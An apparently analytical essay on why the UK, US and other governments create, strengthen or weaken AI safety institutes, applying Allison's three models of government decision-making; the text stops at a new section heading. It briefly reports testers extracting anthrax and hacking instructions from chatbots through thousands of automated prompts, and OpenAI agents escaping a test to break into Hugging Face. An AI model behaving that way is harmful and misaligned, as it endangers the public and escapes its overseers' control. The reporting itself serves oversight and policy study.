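# Why governments create, strengthen or weaken AI safety institutes

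## What AI safety institutes do, and what counts as weakening one

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models, studies their risks and advises government, usually without power to regulate. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Other governments followed. By May 2026, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, also listed Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore. Some of these bodies have "security" or "standards" in their names instead of "safety", but their work is similar enough to compare.

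The leading AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are all American companies, but the United States spends much less on examining their products than Britain, whose AI industry is much smaller. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Explaining this difference requires some idea of what these institutes do and what it would mean for one to get weaker.

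### Testing, research, standards and advice

In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that safety evaluations were central to all three. In an evaluation, testers give a model a set of tasks to learn what it can do and whether its safeguards hold. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the British institute, lists four things to look for: capabilities that would help someone misuse the model, for instance in a cyberattack; harms to society, such as biased outputs; weaknesses in the safeguards; and abilities that might lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving an operator.

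A New York Times reporter watched four British testers try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When direct questions failed, they used an algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts and eventually got the instructions. According to The Indian Express, the same team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. One such result is limited evidence of a model's overall risk. The British AI Security Institute, as the body is now called, evaluated 16 models in its first year. In its review of that year, it explained that it runs suites of tests because no single test is decisive, and that building them had taken thousands of hours. Losing specialists therefore weakens an institute more than their salaries would suggest.

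Much of the institutes' research supports their testing. Araujo and colleagues give the example of British work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. The institutes contribute to standards mostly by writing voluntary guidance, such as the American institute's 2024 draft on how developers should manage the risk of misuse. Not every institute does all of this. Japan's institute announced at the outset that it would do no research and development of its own, and planned to draw on evaluations by its foreign partners.

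The Washington think tank CSIS observed in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) that it is unusual for one government body to combine research, testing and guidance. Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the American institute, defended the combination, arguing that each function supports the others. Her argument has some merit, because a repeatable test gives the writers of a standard something to refer to. Critics whose views Araujo and colleagues collected worried that the institutes would duplicate the work of countries' existing standards bodies.

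Advice to government gets less attention in the 2024 literature than it now deserves. In November 2026 the British institute's two directors briefed the prime minister on the growing risks of AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). According to the Reuters account in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee them, though they were highly uncertain about the second point. Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee, though he was not obliged to. He also chose to set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he announced he would chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

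### Access by consent

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body examines a model before the developer releases it. The developer and the institute first sign an agreement. The developer then gives the testers access to an unreleased version, and they run their tests and report back. The company decides what to fix and when to release the model. The UK government wrote in its institute's founding paper that the institute would not be responsible for release decisions and would not designate any system as "safe".

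Once a model is on the market, an institute can test it much as any customer could. Before release, it needs the developer's permission, and most countries have no law requiring the developer to give it. Before the Bletchley summit, the international meeting on AI safety that Britain hosted in November 2023, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic voluntarily promised the British institute early access to their models. *Safety first?*, a critique by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, points out that governments including the UK's chose this approach instead of binding rules. American practice is similar. In May 2026 NIST, the federal standards agency that houses CAISI, announced pre-deployment testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said the partners had renegotiated earlier agreements to reflect new directives from the commerce secretary.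 Companies can also choose which institutes get access. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing.

Companies agree to testing by an institute partly because experts look for weaknesses in their models for free, and the companies can fix these before malicious attackers find them. Governments also have secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that private testers lack. Araujo and colleagues suggest that companies also expect firmer enforcement if they refuse. A government that rules out regulation reduces that threat, so it probably weakens its institute's bargaining position even if it leaves the institute itself unchanged.

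Unlike an AI safety institute, a regulator can set binding rules and penalise those who break them. CSIS compared the institutes to the American agency that crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings. The comparison holds for testing, but the agency also sets national safety standards, as the Associated Press notes, and an AI safety institute cannot do that.

Opinions differ on whether the institutes' lack of regulatory power is a defect. Araujo and colleagues thought it had kept them small, quick and clear of political trouble. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 analysis from a news site on AI policy, stresses the drawback that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. Yet the same article credits the British institute, which has no regulatory powers either, with considerably more influence inside its own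 government, so legal weakness can't fully explain CAISI's weaker influence. The British arrangement has also been questioned. After OpenAI agents escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, the chair of the Commons science committee asked the minister for AI, in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements.

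The European Union's AI Office, launched in early 2024, has a unit for AI safety, evaluates general-purpose models and represents the EU in the international network of institutes. But it is also a regulator. In *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) contrast the Office, which can exercise legal powers under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, with the British institute, which has none. Article 56 of the act, for example, makes the Office responsible for developing codes of practice under which the makers of the most capable models identify, manage and report systemic risks. Because the Office is supranational, no national government could redirect or close it alone. It is therefore a poor test of why national governments act as they do.

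### How the 2024 description has aged

According to Araujo and colleagues, the first institutes shared three traits: they were technical bodies inside government, had a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI, and had no regulatory powers. In late 2026, the British and American bodies are still technical bodies inside government and still cannot regulate. In December, Downing Street was asking companies to work with the British institute but had no power to require it.

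The safety mandate has lasted less well. In November 2026, CAISI's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which carries the body's newest name, still listed evaluations for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also listed assessing the state of international competition, looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems, and representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". In 2024 Araujo and colleagues wondered whether a second wave of institutes, perhaps starting with France and appealing to developing countries, would put innovation beside safety. One of the founding institutes has since done so. A definition based on what the bodies do holds up better than one based on how a government describes their purpose.

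### Five decisions and seven indicators

A government can create, strengthen, redirect, weaken or abolish an institute. It creates one by setting up a new body or giving an existing one the job, as Singapore did with a university's Digital Trust Centre. It strengthens one by adding money, people, authority or legal protection, and redirects one by changing what it works on while leaving those roughly intact. A loss on any of the seven indicators below counts as weakening. A government abolishes an institute by closing it without a successor that carries on the work. Renaming an institute doesn't count as any of these, though it often happens alongside one of them.

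| Indicator | What a loss looks like |
|---|---|
| Budget | Less money to spend in a year than before, leaving aside one-off grants |
| Staff | Fewer people, or departures of specialists whom the institute cannot replace |
| Leadership | A long vacancy, a string of acting heads, or a dismissal unrelated to the quality of the work |
| Mandate | The government takes tasks away and puts nothing comparable in their place |
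| Access to models | Developers offer later, narrower or no access to unreleased models |
| Freedom to publish | Outside officials stop or delay reports that the institute would earlier have released |
| Independence | People with a political or commercial stake gain a say over tests or findings |

The hardest distinction is between redirecting an institute and weakening it. In 2025 the responsible British minister wrote in the *Letter AI Security Institute* that the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks rather than on work such as solutions to bias and discrimination. The letter also gave it a leading role in testing models wherever they come from. Someone who worries mainly about discrimination will reasonably see the change as a loss. But the institute received a comparably important task, so by the standard in the table this was a redirection.

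Budget is the easiest indicator to look up, but it can mislead. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its budget stayed the same even though its mission changed and its directors left. Independence is also hard to judge, because closeness to political leaders can bring influence as well as interference. The British institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer counts this among the institute's strengths. When CAISI's officials began reporting informally to the White House, the Associated Press found critics who feared that findings would be altered and others who hoped for more prominence and perhaps more money. The test is whether somebody outside the institute can change or hold back a result.

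Indicators of an institute's strength can move in opposite directions, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a finance ministry raises its national institute's budget from 20 million to 40 million, and the staff grows from 50 to 80. In the same year, the technology minister requires his own office to approve every report before publication. A large developer, unhappy with last year's findings, now gives the institute access to its models three days before release instead of a month. The institute has gained budget and staff but lost independence, freedom to publish and access to models. Combining these changes into a single score would require weights that nobody has. It is more useful to assess them separately, because different people made them for different reasons. An account of government decisions may explain what the two ministries did without explaining much about the reduced access,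 which was the developer's decision.

### Why legal form matters

Most of these changes require little more than an executive decision. The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of a government department, and a ministerial letter was enough to alter its priorities. In the United States, the Commerce Department renamed the institute and adjusted its focus in an announcement, as reported at the time by SSTI, an American organisation that follows science and technology policy. Neither change needed a vote. When an executive creates a body by its own decision, that executive or a later one can change it the same way.

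A statutory basis, meaning an act of the legislature that establishes a body or its powers, makes an institute harder to weaken, because the government would have to go back to the legislature to close it or remove duties written into the act. In October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the signatories of a letter urging Congress to authorise the American institute. The House science committee unanimously approved a bill to do so, H.R. 9363, in June 2026, with funding of $20 million a year. Unless an act expressly provides otherwise, though, the executive still controls appointments, hiring and the release of reports, and developers can still decline to share their models.

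Legislation is also slow. The EU began designing its arrangements in 2021 and opened the AI Office in early 2024. Britain announced a taskforce on advanced models in April 2023 and turned it into an institute by November.

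## Three ways to explain a government decision

A ministerial letter was enough to change what the British institute works on. It is harder to explain why the minister wrote it. The usual explanation is that the change served the country, but there are other possibilities. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) set out three ways of explaining what a government does and argued that most people rely on one of them without noticing. His example was the naval blockade of Cuba that President Kennedy announced in October 1962, after a spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missiles on the island.

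Allison compared foreign policy to chess. A person who sees only the moves on a screen will assume that one player is trying to win. After several games, that person might suspect that the pieces belong to separate organisations, each moving its own set by a fixed routine. Or several players might share control of the pieces, want different things and bargain over every move. A rook's move could then lose the side a knight and achieve nothing except to give the rook the job of guarding the king.

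### The blockade explained three ways

The rational-policy account, Allison's Model I, treats the government as a single decision-maker and its action as a choice. The analyst works out the government's goals, its options and the likely consequences of each, then shows that the chosen option served the goals best. The analyst infers the goals from the action, assuming that a nation must have had a goal that the action would serve. The model also implies that a government becomes less likely to choose an option as its disadvantages grow.

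Kennedy's advisers, a group called the ExCom, considered six courses of action. They could do nothing, since the United States was already within range of Soviet missiles. Diplomacy would give the Soviets time to make the missiles operational. A secret approach to Castro would be little use because Soviet troops controlled the weapons. An invasion would set American soldiers against 20,000 Soviet ones, and an air strike would kill Russians and might still miss some missiles. On this account, Kennedy chose the sixth option, a blockade, because it was firm without being an attack, left the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, to decide whether his ships would sail on, relied on the American navy close to home, and kept stronger measures in reserve.

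The organisational-routines account, Model II, treats a government decision as an output that agencies produce by following their procedures. It describes a government as a loose alliance of organisations, each with its own responsibilities and priorities and a limited set of things it knows how to do. Leaders can choose from what the organisations already do and disrupt their routines, but they can't control those routines in detail. To explain what an agency did today, the analyst looks at what it was doing yesterday. Sharp change is rare and usually follows a crisis that has discredited the old procedures.

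Much of the Cuban missile crisis looks different when explained this way. On 12 September a CIA agent in Cuba saw the rear of a strategic missile. Agents' reports normally took nine to twelve days to reach Washington, and this one arrived on 21 September, two days after the heads of intelligence met and concluded that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. On 4 October a committee approved a flight over the western end of the island. The successful flight did not take place until ten days later, partly because the CIA and the Air Force had been arguing about whose pilots should fly. Kennedy thought that if the photographs had come a week later, his government would probably have chosen less prudently.

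Routines also shaped the options. Kennedy and most of the ExCom at first liked the idea of a "surgical" strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force drew on its existing contingency plans and proposed a much larger attack, with up to 500 sorties against missile sites, airports and storage depots. An Air Force general told Kennedy that a surgical strike could be no more than 90 per cent effective. Air Force planners had classed the missiles as "mobile" and had not studied the smaller strike in detail. When civilian experts did so the following week, they found that moving and reassembling a missile took six days, and the surgical strike became an option again. The Navy had its own plan for the blockade, and Kennedy ordered it to draw the line closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time. Allison calculated from the position of the first ship the Navy boarded that the line had not moved, though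 he admitted that parts of his reconstruction were speculative.

The bargaining account, Model III, treats a government's action as a political outcome. The actors are individuals in particular jobs. Their jobs give them duties, information and some bargaining power, and they bring their own convictions and obligations. Established channels determine who takes part in which decision. The result may be one side's victory, a compromise that nobody wanted, or a muddle. To explain the action, the analyst looks for the bargain that produced it.

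Kennedy had publicly denied that there were offensive missiles in Cuba and had promised to act if any appeared. Congressional elections were weeks away. Doing nothing would therefore not have served him politically, whatever its strategic merits, and he first preferred an air strike. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, initially thought the missiles made little military difference, but he argued for a blockade once he understood that the president needed a strong response. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter and close aide, joined them. Supporters of the air strike included the military chiefs and the head of the CIA, and Allison thought their identity mattered more than their arguments. He added that if the missiles had been found in April 1961, Robert Kennedy and Sorensen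 would not have been in the group that decided, and the result would most probably have been an air strike.

In that counterfactual, the country's interests and weapons stay roughly the same, but different people make a different decision, so it matters a great deal which account is used. Allison thought the accounts could complement each other. He expected routines to explain how agencies carry out decisions, and bargaining to explain what happens when there are many options and the people choosing are strongly divided. The national interest explained why there would be some forceful response.

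### What each account predicts for an institute

Allison limited his analysis to foreign policy, though he noted that analysts of other areas use similar models. He also pointed out that a crisis suits the rational-policy account unusually well, because a few people at the top decide under an extreme threat. If routines and bargaining mattered even in a crisis, they should matter at least as much in ordinary administration, where governments make most of their decisions about AI safety institutes.

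If a government chooses the best means to its goals, an institute's size and powers should depend on the country's stake in AI and the evidence of risk. A country with leading AI developers, or one whose banks and hospitals depend on their products, should spend more on testing than a country with neither. The government should give the institute more money or authority when new evidence of danger appears, probably within a budget cycle or two, and less when the evidence is reassuring. It should also want less testing if it believes testing slows its companies down in a race with a rival, and it has less need of a separate body if its intelligence agencies can already test models.

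Low American spending on CAISI seems to count against this account, since the leading developers are American, but it doesn't refute it. The US government may do its testing elsewhere, or may care more about speed. Either explanation needs evidence besides the small budget.

The organisational-routines account is harder to apply to a new institute, which has no routines of its own. The routines that matter at first are those of its host, the ministry, agency or research centre where the government places it. A standards agency has routines for measuring things, convening companies and publishing drafts for comment, while a university centre has routines for running research projects. The account predicts that an institute will resemble its host in what it produces, whom it hires and how freely it publishes.

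It also predicts slow change. Budgets should move in small steps from last year's figure, as CAISI's three identical years of funding suggest, and new tasks should end up attached to old programmes. In one of Allison's examples, from American military intelligence, General Marshall asked in 1940 for a new branch to evaluate information. The service got more staff, but most went into its existing espionage programme. On this account, a minister who tells a testing team to work on industrial competitiveness should expect much the same tests under new headings. How well an institute keeps its purpose may also depend on its distance from the rest of government. Drezner (2000), in *Ideas, bureaucratic politics, and the crafting of foreign policy*, suggests that agencies built around a mission face a trade-off between surviving and thriving.

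According to the bargaining account, outcomes depend on which people are involved, what posts they hold and what access they have to the decision. If an indifferent minister replaces a supportive one, the institute's fortunes should change even though the risks and the routines have not. An institute whose senior staff speak to the head of government should do better than an equally competent one several layers down. Access can also fail for trivial reasons. John McCone, the head of the CIA, told Kennedy in August 1962 that he suspected the Soviets would send missiles to Cuba. He then left for a month's honeymoon on the Riviera and sent his deputy telegrams about it. Knowing that the president had received the idea coolly, the deputy was reluctant to circulate the telegrams outside the agency.

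The predictions differ most clearly when something changes:

| Event | Rational-policy account | Organisational-routines account | Bargaining account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find a dangerous capability | Money or authority increases to match the risk | The institute runs more of the tests it already has | The effect depends on who brings the finding to the leader, and what that person wants |
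| The institute moves to another ministry | Its work changes only if the government's goals have changed | Its work drifts towards the new host's habits over some years | One minister loses control of it at once and another gains it |
| Its main sponsor leaves office | Little changes | Little changes | It loses money, tasks or access unless someone else takes up its cause |
| A government with different goals takes office | Mandate and spending change to fit the new goals | Most of the work carries on | The result depends on who gets the relevant posts |

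Policy diffusion, the spread of a policy because governments respond to what others have done, can be compatible with all three accounts, though none deals with it specifically. A government might copy a foreign institute because it has learned from that institute, because copying is easier than designing a new one, or because an official wants a seat at international meetings.

### Objections to the models

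An analyst can make almost any act look rational after the fact. In *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, Krasner (1972) describes how an analyst who already knows what the state did can attribute to its leaders whatever values the act would maximise. If a government doubles its AI safety institute's budget, the analyst can say it values safety. If it halves the budget, the analyst can say it values growth, and if it leaves the budget alone, that it struck a balance. Because this method can account for all three decisions, it doesn't explain why the government made one rather than another.

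Careful users of the model can test a supposed goal against the details of what a government did. Allison describes how two RAND specialists, Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, did this with possible Soviet motives. They rejected the idea that Moscow only wanted to probe American intentions, because the Soviets were also installing intermediate-range missiles, which were more expensive and easier to see than a probe required. A goal can be tested this way if it implies something about the details. For an AI safety institute, the details might be which models it tests, whether it has security-cleared staff, or whether the government acts on its reports.

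A different criticism is that Allison made the rational-policy account too weak to compete with the other two. *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) points out that a rational actor can have several goals, care about the future, be uncertain, and anticipate what others will do. Allison's formal statement of the model largely ignores the last three, and he often looks for one overriding goal. Bendor and Hammond illustrate the omission with a simple game. If the Americans inspect Cuba closely, the Soviets do better to send no missiles. If the Soviets send none, the Americans would rather save effort by inspecting only casually. But then the Soviets want to send missiles, which makes close inspection worthwhile again. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so each side does best to make its choice unpredictable.

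A developer and an institute could be in a similar position when one decides how carefully to prepare a model and the other decides how closely to test it. Behaviour that looks erratic may therefore be rational. Bendor and Hammond are right that the account deserves a fair test in its stronger form. But each added goal or uncertainty makes it harder to refute, so anyone who adds one should say what it would lead a government to do.

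Bendor and Hammond also found it hard to tell Models II and III apart. They classify models of policymaking by whether there is one decision-maker or many, whether the decision-makers share goals, whether they are fully rational, and whether they have full information. In Model II, Allison describes people with limited powers of calculation who seem to share goals, but he also describes agencies with conflicting aims that bargain with each other. The players in Model III always have conflicting goals, and Allison never quite settles how rational they are, so both models can fall into the same category.

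The ten-day delay before the successful flight over Cuba shows how the explanations can overlap. Allison's organisational explanation treats it as a dispute over jurisdiction between the CIA and the Air Force, while in his bargaining explanation McCone has to win over a hesitant committee. One way to separate the two is to imagine different people working in the same agencies under the same procedures. The organisational explanation fits better if the delay would still have happened, and the bargaining explanation fits better if a different CIA director would have got the plane up in two days. Sometimes the evidence doesn't settle the question, and the two explanations do equally well.

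Bendor and Hammond's most technical objection is that some of Allison's propositions don't follow from his premises. Model II moves from the premise that organisations follow simple rules to the conclusion that their behaviour is simple and changes little. They give a counterexample in which each year's decision depends only on the one before:

next value = 3.7 × current value × (1 − current value)

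Starting from 0.4, the rule gives 0.888, then 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913, and the values never settle. An observer who saw only the numbers would probably take them for random. The example proves only that something can follow a rule without changing slowly. It is not meant to describe how ministries set budgets. An organisation with many rules can also be unpredictable simply because outsiders may not know which rule it will apply.

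Slow change in institutes is only weak evidence that organisational routines are the cause, because a tight budget or a stable set of goals would produce the same pattern. To support the organisational-routines account, an investigator needs to find a specific routine, such as a hiring rule, a publication procedure or a set of tests that staff already knew how to run, and show that it shaped the result.

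Routines also help organisations act, which Allison's treatment tends to obscure. Bendor and Hammond trace Model II back to the organisation theorist Herbert Simon, who saw routine as a way for people with limited attention to do more than they otherwise could. They question how well the United States could have photographed the missiles or run a blockade without established procedures. The British institute's suites of tests are routines in this sense. They let it examine a new model quickly, though they may also make it slow to take up a new subject.

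Krasner challenged the organisational account by asking how President Nixon could have gone to China if each year's policy is always a small adjustment of the previous year's. Allison allowed for dramatic change after a crisis, but Nixon's visit did not follow an obvious failure of procedure. A sudden change in an institute's work without a preceding failure should therefore count against the organisational account.

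Krasner mainly attacked the idea that presidents have to bargain with their own officials. The president appoints most of the important ones, can dismiss them, and decides who gets to speak to him. Robert Kennedy took part in the missile crisis discussions because his brother wanted him there, though his job didn't entitle him to a place. Officials don't always defend the interests of the department they run, despite the bargaining account's best-known saying, "where you stand depends on where you sit". McNamara ran the Pentagon but argued against the air strike that his generals wanted. Krasner thought agencies make policy on their own only when the president isn't paying attention. He also thought it dangerous to believe that the bureaucracy controls policy, because voters would then have no one to hold responsible.

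Some evidence supports him. Bendor and Hammond cite a 1975 study in which Wilfrid Kohl tested several models of how presidents deal with subordinates. Kohl found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and his aides paid little attention or had no clear preference. Bendor and Hammond also doubt that Kennedy bargained much with the ExCom. Still, a leader's control has limits. Subordinates may have allies in the legislature, and they often know more than the leader about what is happening and whether anyone is carrying out his orders.

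The bargaining account is more useful if its predictions take Krasner's objection into account. An AI safety institute is small, and heads of government will ignore it most of the time. In those periods the wishes of ministers, officials and companies should matter most. When a frightening model or a diplomatic summit brings the leader in, both the outcome and the choice of advisers should follow the leader's preferences. An investigator therefore has to establish how much attention the leader was paying before deciding which kind of explanation to look for.

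Officials with the same interests can also disagree. Two advisers may both want to prevent a catastrophe but differ on whether current models could cause one. Bendor and Hammond stress that Allison did not properly separate such disagreements from conflicts over goals. The distinction matters a great deal for AI, where informed people hold very different beliefs about the risk. Good test results should bring people together if they disagree about the facts, but will probably change little if those people are defending budgets or careers.

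Allison revised his book on the crisis with Philip Zelikow in 1999. Bernstein (2000), in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that the new edition neither explained the crisis nor resolved some of the conceptual problems of the original. For someone applying the three models to a different subject, the conceptual problems matter more than the failure to explain the crisis, and they are a reason to treat the models as three sets of questions rather than as finished theories.

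### How a case can separate the accounts

Pearl Harbor is an example of a useful test. By 7 December 1941 the American commander of the Pacific Fleet had received a formal war warning, news that Japan had changed its codes, and reports that Japanese diplomats were burning their papers. He clearly wanted to protect the fleet. Allison derives four predictions from that goal and those warnings: the fleet would be out of the harbour, planes would be patrolling around the island, the warning centre would be staffed, and the Navy would have notified the Army. All four were wrong. The Navy followed the same routine on 7 December as it had the day before, as the organisational-routines account predicts.

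The example works because the goal was clear beforehand and the accounts predicted different things. With an AI safety institute, an investigator can take the government's goals from budget papers, founding documents and speeches that predate the decision. The next step, before looking at what happened, is to write down what each account predicts, including the names of the people who matter in the bargaining account. Evidence that all three accounts predict, such as a press release in which the government says the change will protect the public, does little to show which account is right.

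The available documents bias the comparison toward the rational-policy account, because governments publish reasons for their decisions but seldom the arguments that came before. Allison noted that memoirs tend to treat such bargaining gently. He quotes an expert on this kind of politics who, if forced to choose, would take partial interviews with participants over the documents. But participants have reasons to exaggerate their influence, and each knows only a small part of the story. For a recent decision, a lack of evidence for bargaining may mean only that no participant has described it yet.

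Bayes' rule makes explicit how much a piece of evidence should count. It multiplies the initial probability of each account by the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that account were true. It then divides each result by the sum of all the results to give the updated probabilities. Suppose a government renames its institute and the work stays the same. All the numbers below are invented for illustration.

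| Account | Initial probability | Likelihood of "the work stayed the same after a renaming" | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational-policy | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.100 | 0.18 |
| Organisational-routines | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 0.47 |
| Bargaining | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.35 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.567 | 1.00 |

A government that renames a body because its goals have changed would usually change the work as well, so the likelihood under the rational-policy account is only 0.3. Staff who follow their routines would very probably carry on with the same work, so the likelihood under the organisational-routines account is 0.8. The bargaining account falls in between, because a new name might be a concession to an official who wanted the institute closed. The organisational-routines account comes out only slightly ahead. If the bargaining likelihood were also 0.8, the two accounts would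 each have a probability of 0.42.

The calculation also assumes that exactly one account is true, which is a worse problem than the invented numbers. Raising the probability of one account must therefore lower the combined probability of the others. But a minister might rename the institute to signal a new priority, the director might persuade the minister to leave its programme alone, and the staff might keep running the tests they already have. All three accounts would then be partly correct. The figure of 0.47 would not mean that routines explain 47 per cent of the decision, nor would it be a sensible probability that routines were involved.

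Real cases seem to combine the three explanations. In *Military Intervention*, Kessler (2003) compared the American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs with the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. He found that in both cases the national interest created the pressure to act, organisations structured the options, and individuals with competing interests made the final decision, with the top leader dominating. He also found that memories of earlier interventions strongly influenced the participants, a factor he thought Allison had missed.

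Comparing combinations of accounts could repair the calculation. Three accounts give eight combinations, including the one in which none of them played a part, and each would need its own likelihood. Nobody has the data to estimate those likelihoods. It is more practical to divide the decision into parts and ask about each separately. Who proposed the new name, and what did that person hope to gain? What were the testers doing in the month before the announcement and the month after? If someone tried and failed to cut the testers' programme, who prevented it?

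## United Kingdom, 2023 to 2026: a body that outlived the government that made it

Since 2023 the British institute has served three prime ministers from two parties. It has had three directors and changed its name, and the government has abolished the ministry that housed it. Any of these changes could have weakened it, but in October 2026 ministers gave it another £120 million. Ministers also promised in January 2025 to give the institute a statutory basis, but almost two years later it still had none.

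### A prime minister's project

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the Foundation Model Taskforce, later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, to study the most advanced AI models. It had £100 million of public money, and officials modelled it on Britain's COVID-19 vaccine unit, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor, and the team recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

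A month later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic came to Downing Street. They talked about what AI could do for the British economy until Sunak surprised them by asking about the risks. By the end of the meeting each had agreed to let the taskforce test models before release. Sunak announced in June that the companies would give "early or priority access", though his staff were still working out what the phrase meant.

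The government asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run a copy. The companies refused, because if they gave their most valuable property to one government, others would ask for it too. Officials soon realised that they could run their planned tests through a chat window, so they dropped the request, and some privately admitted that it had been a mistake. TIME describes the episode as an early lesson in who held the power.

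The institute and the companies still had to agree on who could see the tests, since a company that saw them might train its model to pass. The companies promised to keep no logs, and the testers promised not to type in classified information. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, explained that testers instead ask about a harmless virus, because a model that can give detailed laboratory advice about that one could do the same for a dangerous one.

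In November Sunak hosted the summit at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, explained the timing to MPs the following week, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He thought the risk from existing models was relatively low. But GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and Clifford expected companies to release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times as much investment behind them. Nobody could predict what those models would be able to do.

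The government was therefore responding to a forecast of danger, which can be rational. It had also considered at least one alternative, a narrow AI bill, which the committee had recommended. When Tracey Crouch, a Conservative MP, asked why the government hadn't introduced one, Emran Mian, the senior official responsible for digital technology, answered that existing regulators had not shown that they lacked powers over the everyday uses of AI. He said the gap was in the safety of frontier models, where the most urgent need was for people who could test them. That is a reason to test before legislating, but it explains less well why the testers should sit in a new unit in a ministry rather than at a university or at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

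It also does not explain why Britain went first, since every large government had seen ChatGPT and could have made the same forecast. Clifford told the committee that no other country outside the United States had a world-leading frontier company, but Britain's, Google DeepMind, had been in London for years. In 2023, Britain also had a prime minister who took a personal interest in the subject and had invited foreign leaders to discuss it on a fixed date. Clifford said it had been important to hold the summit quickly, and the technology secretary had boasted that Britain could build its institute faster than others because the taskforce already existed.

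Krasner's point about leaders who pay attention applies here. Under a prime minister who cared less about technology, the same ministry with the same forecasts would probably have produced something slower and smaller, perhaps a research programme.

### Why Labour kept it

Sunak lost the July 2024 general election to Keir Starmer's Labour Party. His AI adviser, Henry de Zoete, who had led the work on the summit and on setting up the institute, left his post the same month, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. The institute had lost its two most important supporters, and the bargaining account predicts that it would decline unless it found new ones.

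The institute's funding increased. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article from September 2026, puts the government's 2025 grant at £240 million and the institute's annual budget at about £66 million. At that rate, the grant would last about three and a half years. The Indian Express reported that by May 2026 the institute had roughly 100 staff and £360 million in total government backing. The grants are hard to compare because they cover different periods.

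| Period | Prime minister | Who ran the body | New money |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to November 2023 | Sunak | Ian Hogarth, chair of the taskforce | £100 million |
| November 2023 to July 2024 | Sunak | Oliver Ilott, founding director | |
| July 2024 to autumn 2025 | Starmer | Ilott | £240 million |
| Autumn 2025 to July 2026 | Starmer | Adam Beaumont, interim director | |
| From July 2026 | Burnham | Beaumont, then Henry de Zoete from August | £120 million |

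Labour had good reasons to keep the institute. Before the election it had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and a government that means to regulate those companies needs people who understand their products. The institute also had parliamentary support. In May 2024 the Commons science committee urged the next government to continue "empowering" it to recruit, as Research Professional News reported, and to name any developer that refused to submit its models for testing, according to WiredGov. But a House of Lords report, covered by Tech Monitor, argued that a narrow focus on safety could leave Britain behind in AI, and a new government that wanted growth could have used that report to justify a cut.

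The institute also survived partly through inertia. It was part of a ministry, with staff, offices and agreements with companies, all of which carry on after an election unless someone decides to stop them. The organisational-routines account explains this survival, but not a grant of £240 million, which someone had to decide to make.

It is unclear whether a new sponsor rescued the institute, because government documents from Labour's first months give reasons for supporting it without naming who argued for it. Ilott, the founding director, went on to run AI policy for the whole ministry on an interim basis, and Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became Starmer's AI adviser in August 2025, as BusinessCloud reported. But by then Labour had been in office for a year and had publicly committed itself to the institute, so Leung's appointment looks more like a result of that support than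 its cause.

The institute may not have needed anyone to defend it, because few people opposed it and closing it would have saved little money. It gave AI companies free testing and did not order them to do anything. TIME pointed out that the government had an incentive not to antagonise the companies, since they could expand or withdraw an industry that ministers hoped would help a struggling economy.

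### A new name in Munich

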